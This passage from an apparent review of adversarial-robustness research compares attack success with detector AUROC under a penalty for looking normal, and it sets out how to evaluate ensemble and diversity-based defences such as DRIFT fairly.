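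Neither attack tried to avoid the detector, but a third test added a penalty for departing from the normal pattern. The table shows how often the attack worked before any blocking, along with the detector's AUROC. This is the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more abnormal than a random harmless input (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Weight on appearing normal | Attack success before blocking (%) | AUROC |
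|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 88.2 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 42.1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.52 |

On average, the attack could not be both highly successful and hard to detect. But the figures don't include the share of attempts that did both, which a defender needs to know. At a penalty weight of 1, the average attack still looked abnormal, but the AUROC of 0.78 means attacks and harmless inputs overlapped considerably. The penalty also pulled each attack towards the centre of the normal range, when staying just inside the edge would have been enough, so a more precise attack might do better.

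### Which kinds of diversity have evidence behind them?

Gradient divergence has the most direct support, because removing the penalties from DRIFT's training nearly eliminated its robustness to adaptive attacks, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Comparing predictions from different inputs also looks promising, though most of the evidence comes from attackers who ignored the detector. The results for the three detectors and the eight purifiers give much less support for relying on different architectures or different-looking mechanisms.

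To show that diversity helps, an evaluation has to test attacks on the whole system, including its random choices and its rule for combining answers. Checking whether perturbations built for one component also fool another measures transfer, but a joint attack can succeed even when those perturbations don't transfer.

The combination and its best single component should also be tested with the same perturbation budget and attack effort. The best single component might be one model trained on several kinds of attack. Mistakes about budgets can change the result completely. Zhang and colleagues corrected an earlier version of their evaluation because a bug had made the perturbations ten times larger than the defence's budget allowed. Even in a correct test, a failed attack can look like real robustness if only one budget is used. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) traces this concern to earlier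 work that recommended testing at several budgets. When an attacker can query a pool of models with several inputs, it also helps to report systemic adversarial robustness, which reflects how few inputs it takes to break the pool.

Finally, the attacker needs surrogates that were not used to train the defence. Ensemble members trained to resist each other's perturbations may still be vulnerable to one from an unrelated model. The surrogates should include both robust and ordinary networks, since each kind was a poor surrogate for the other in Djilani and colleagues' tests.
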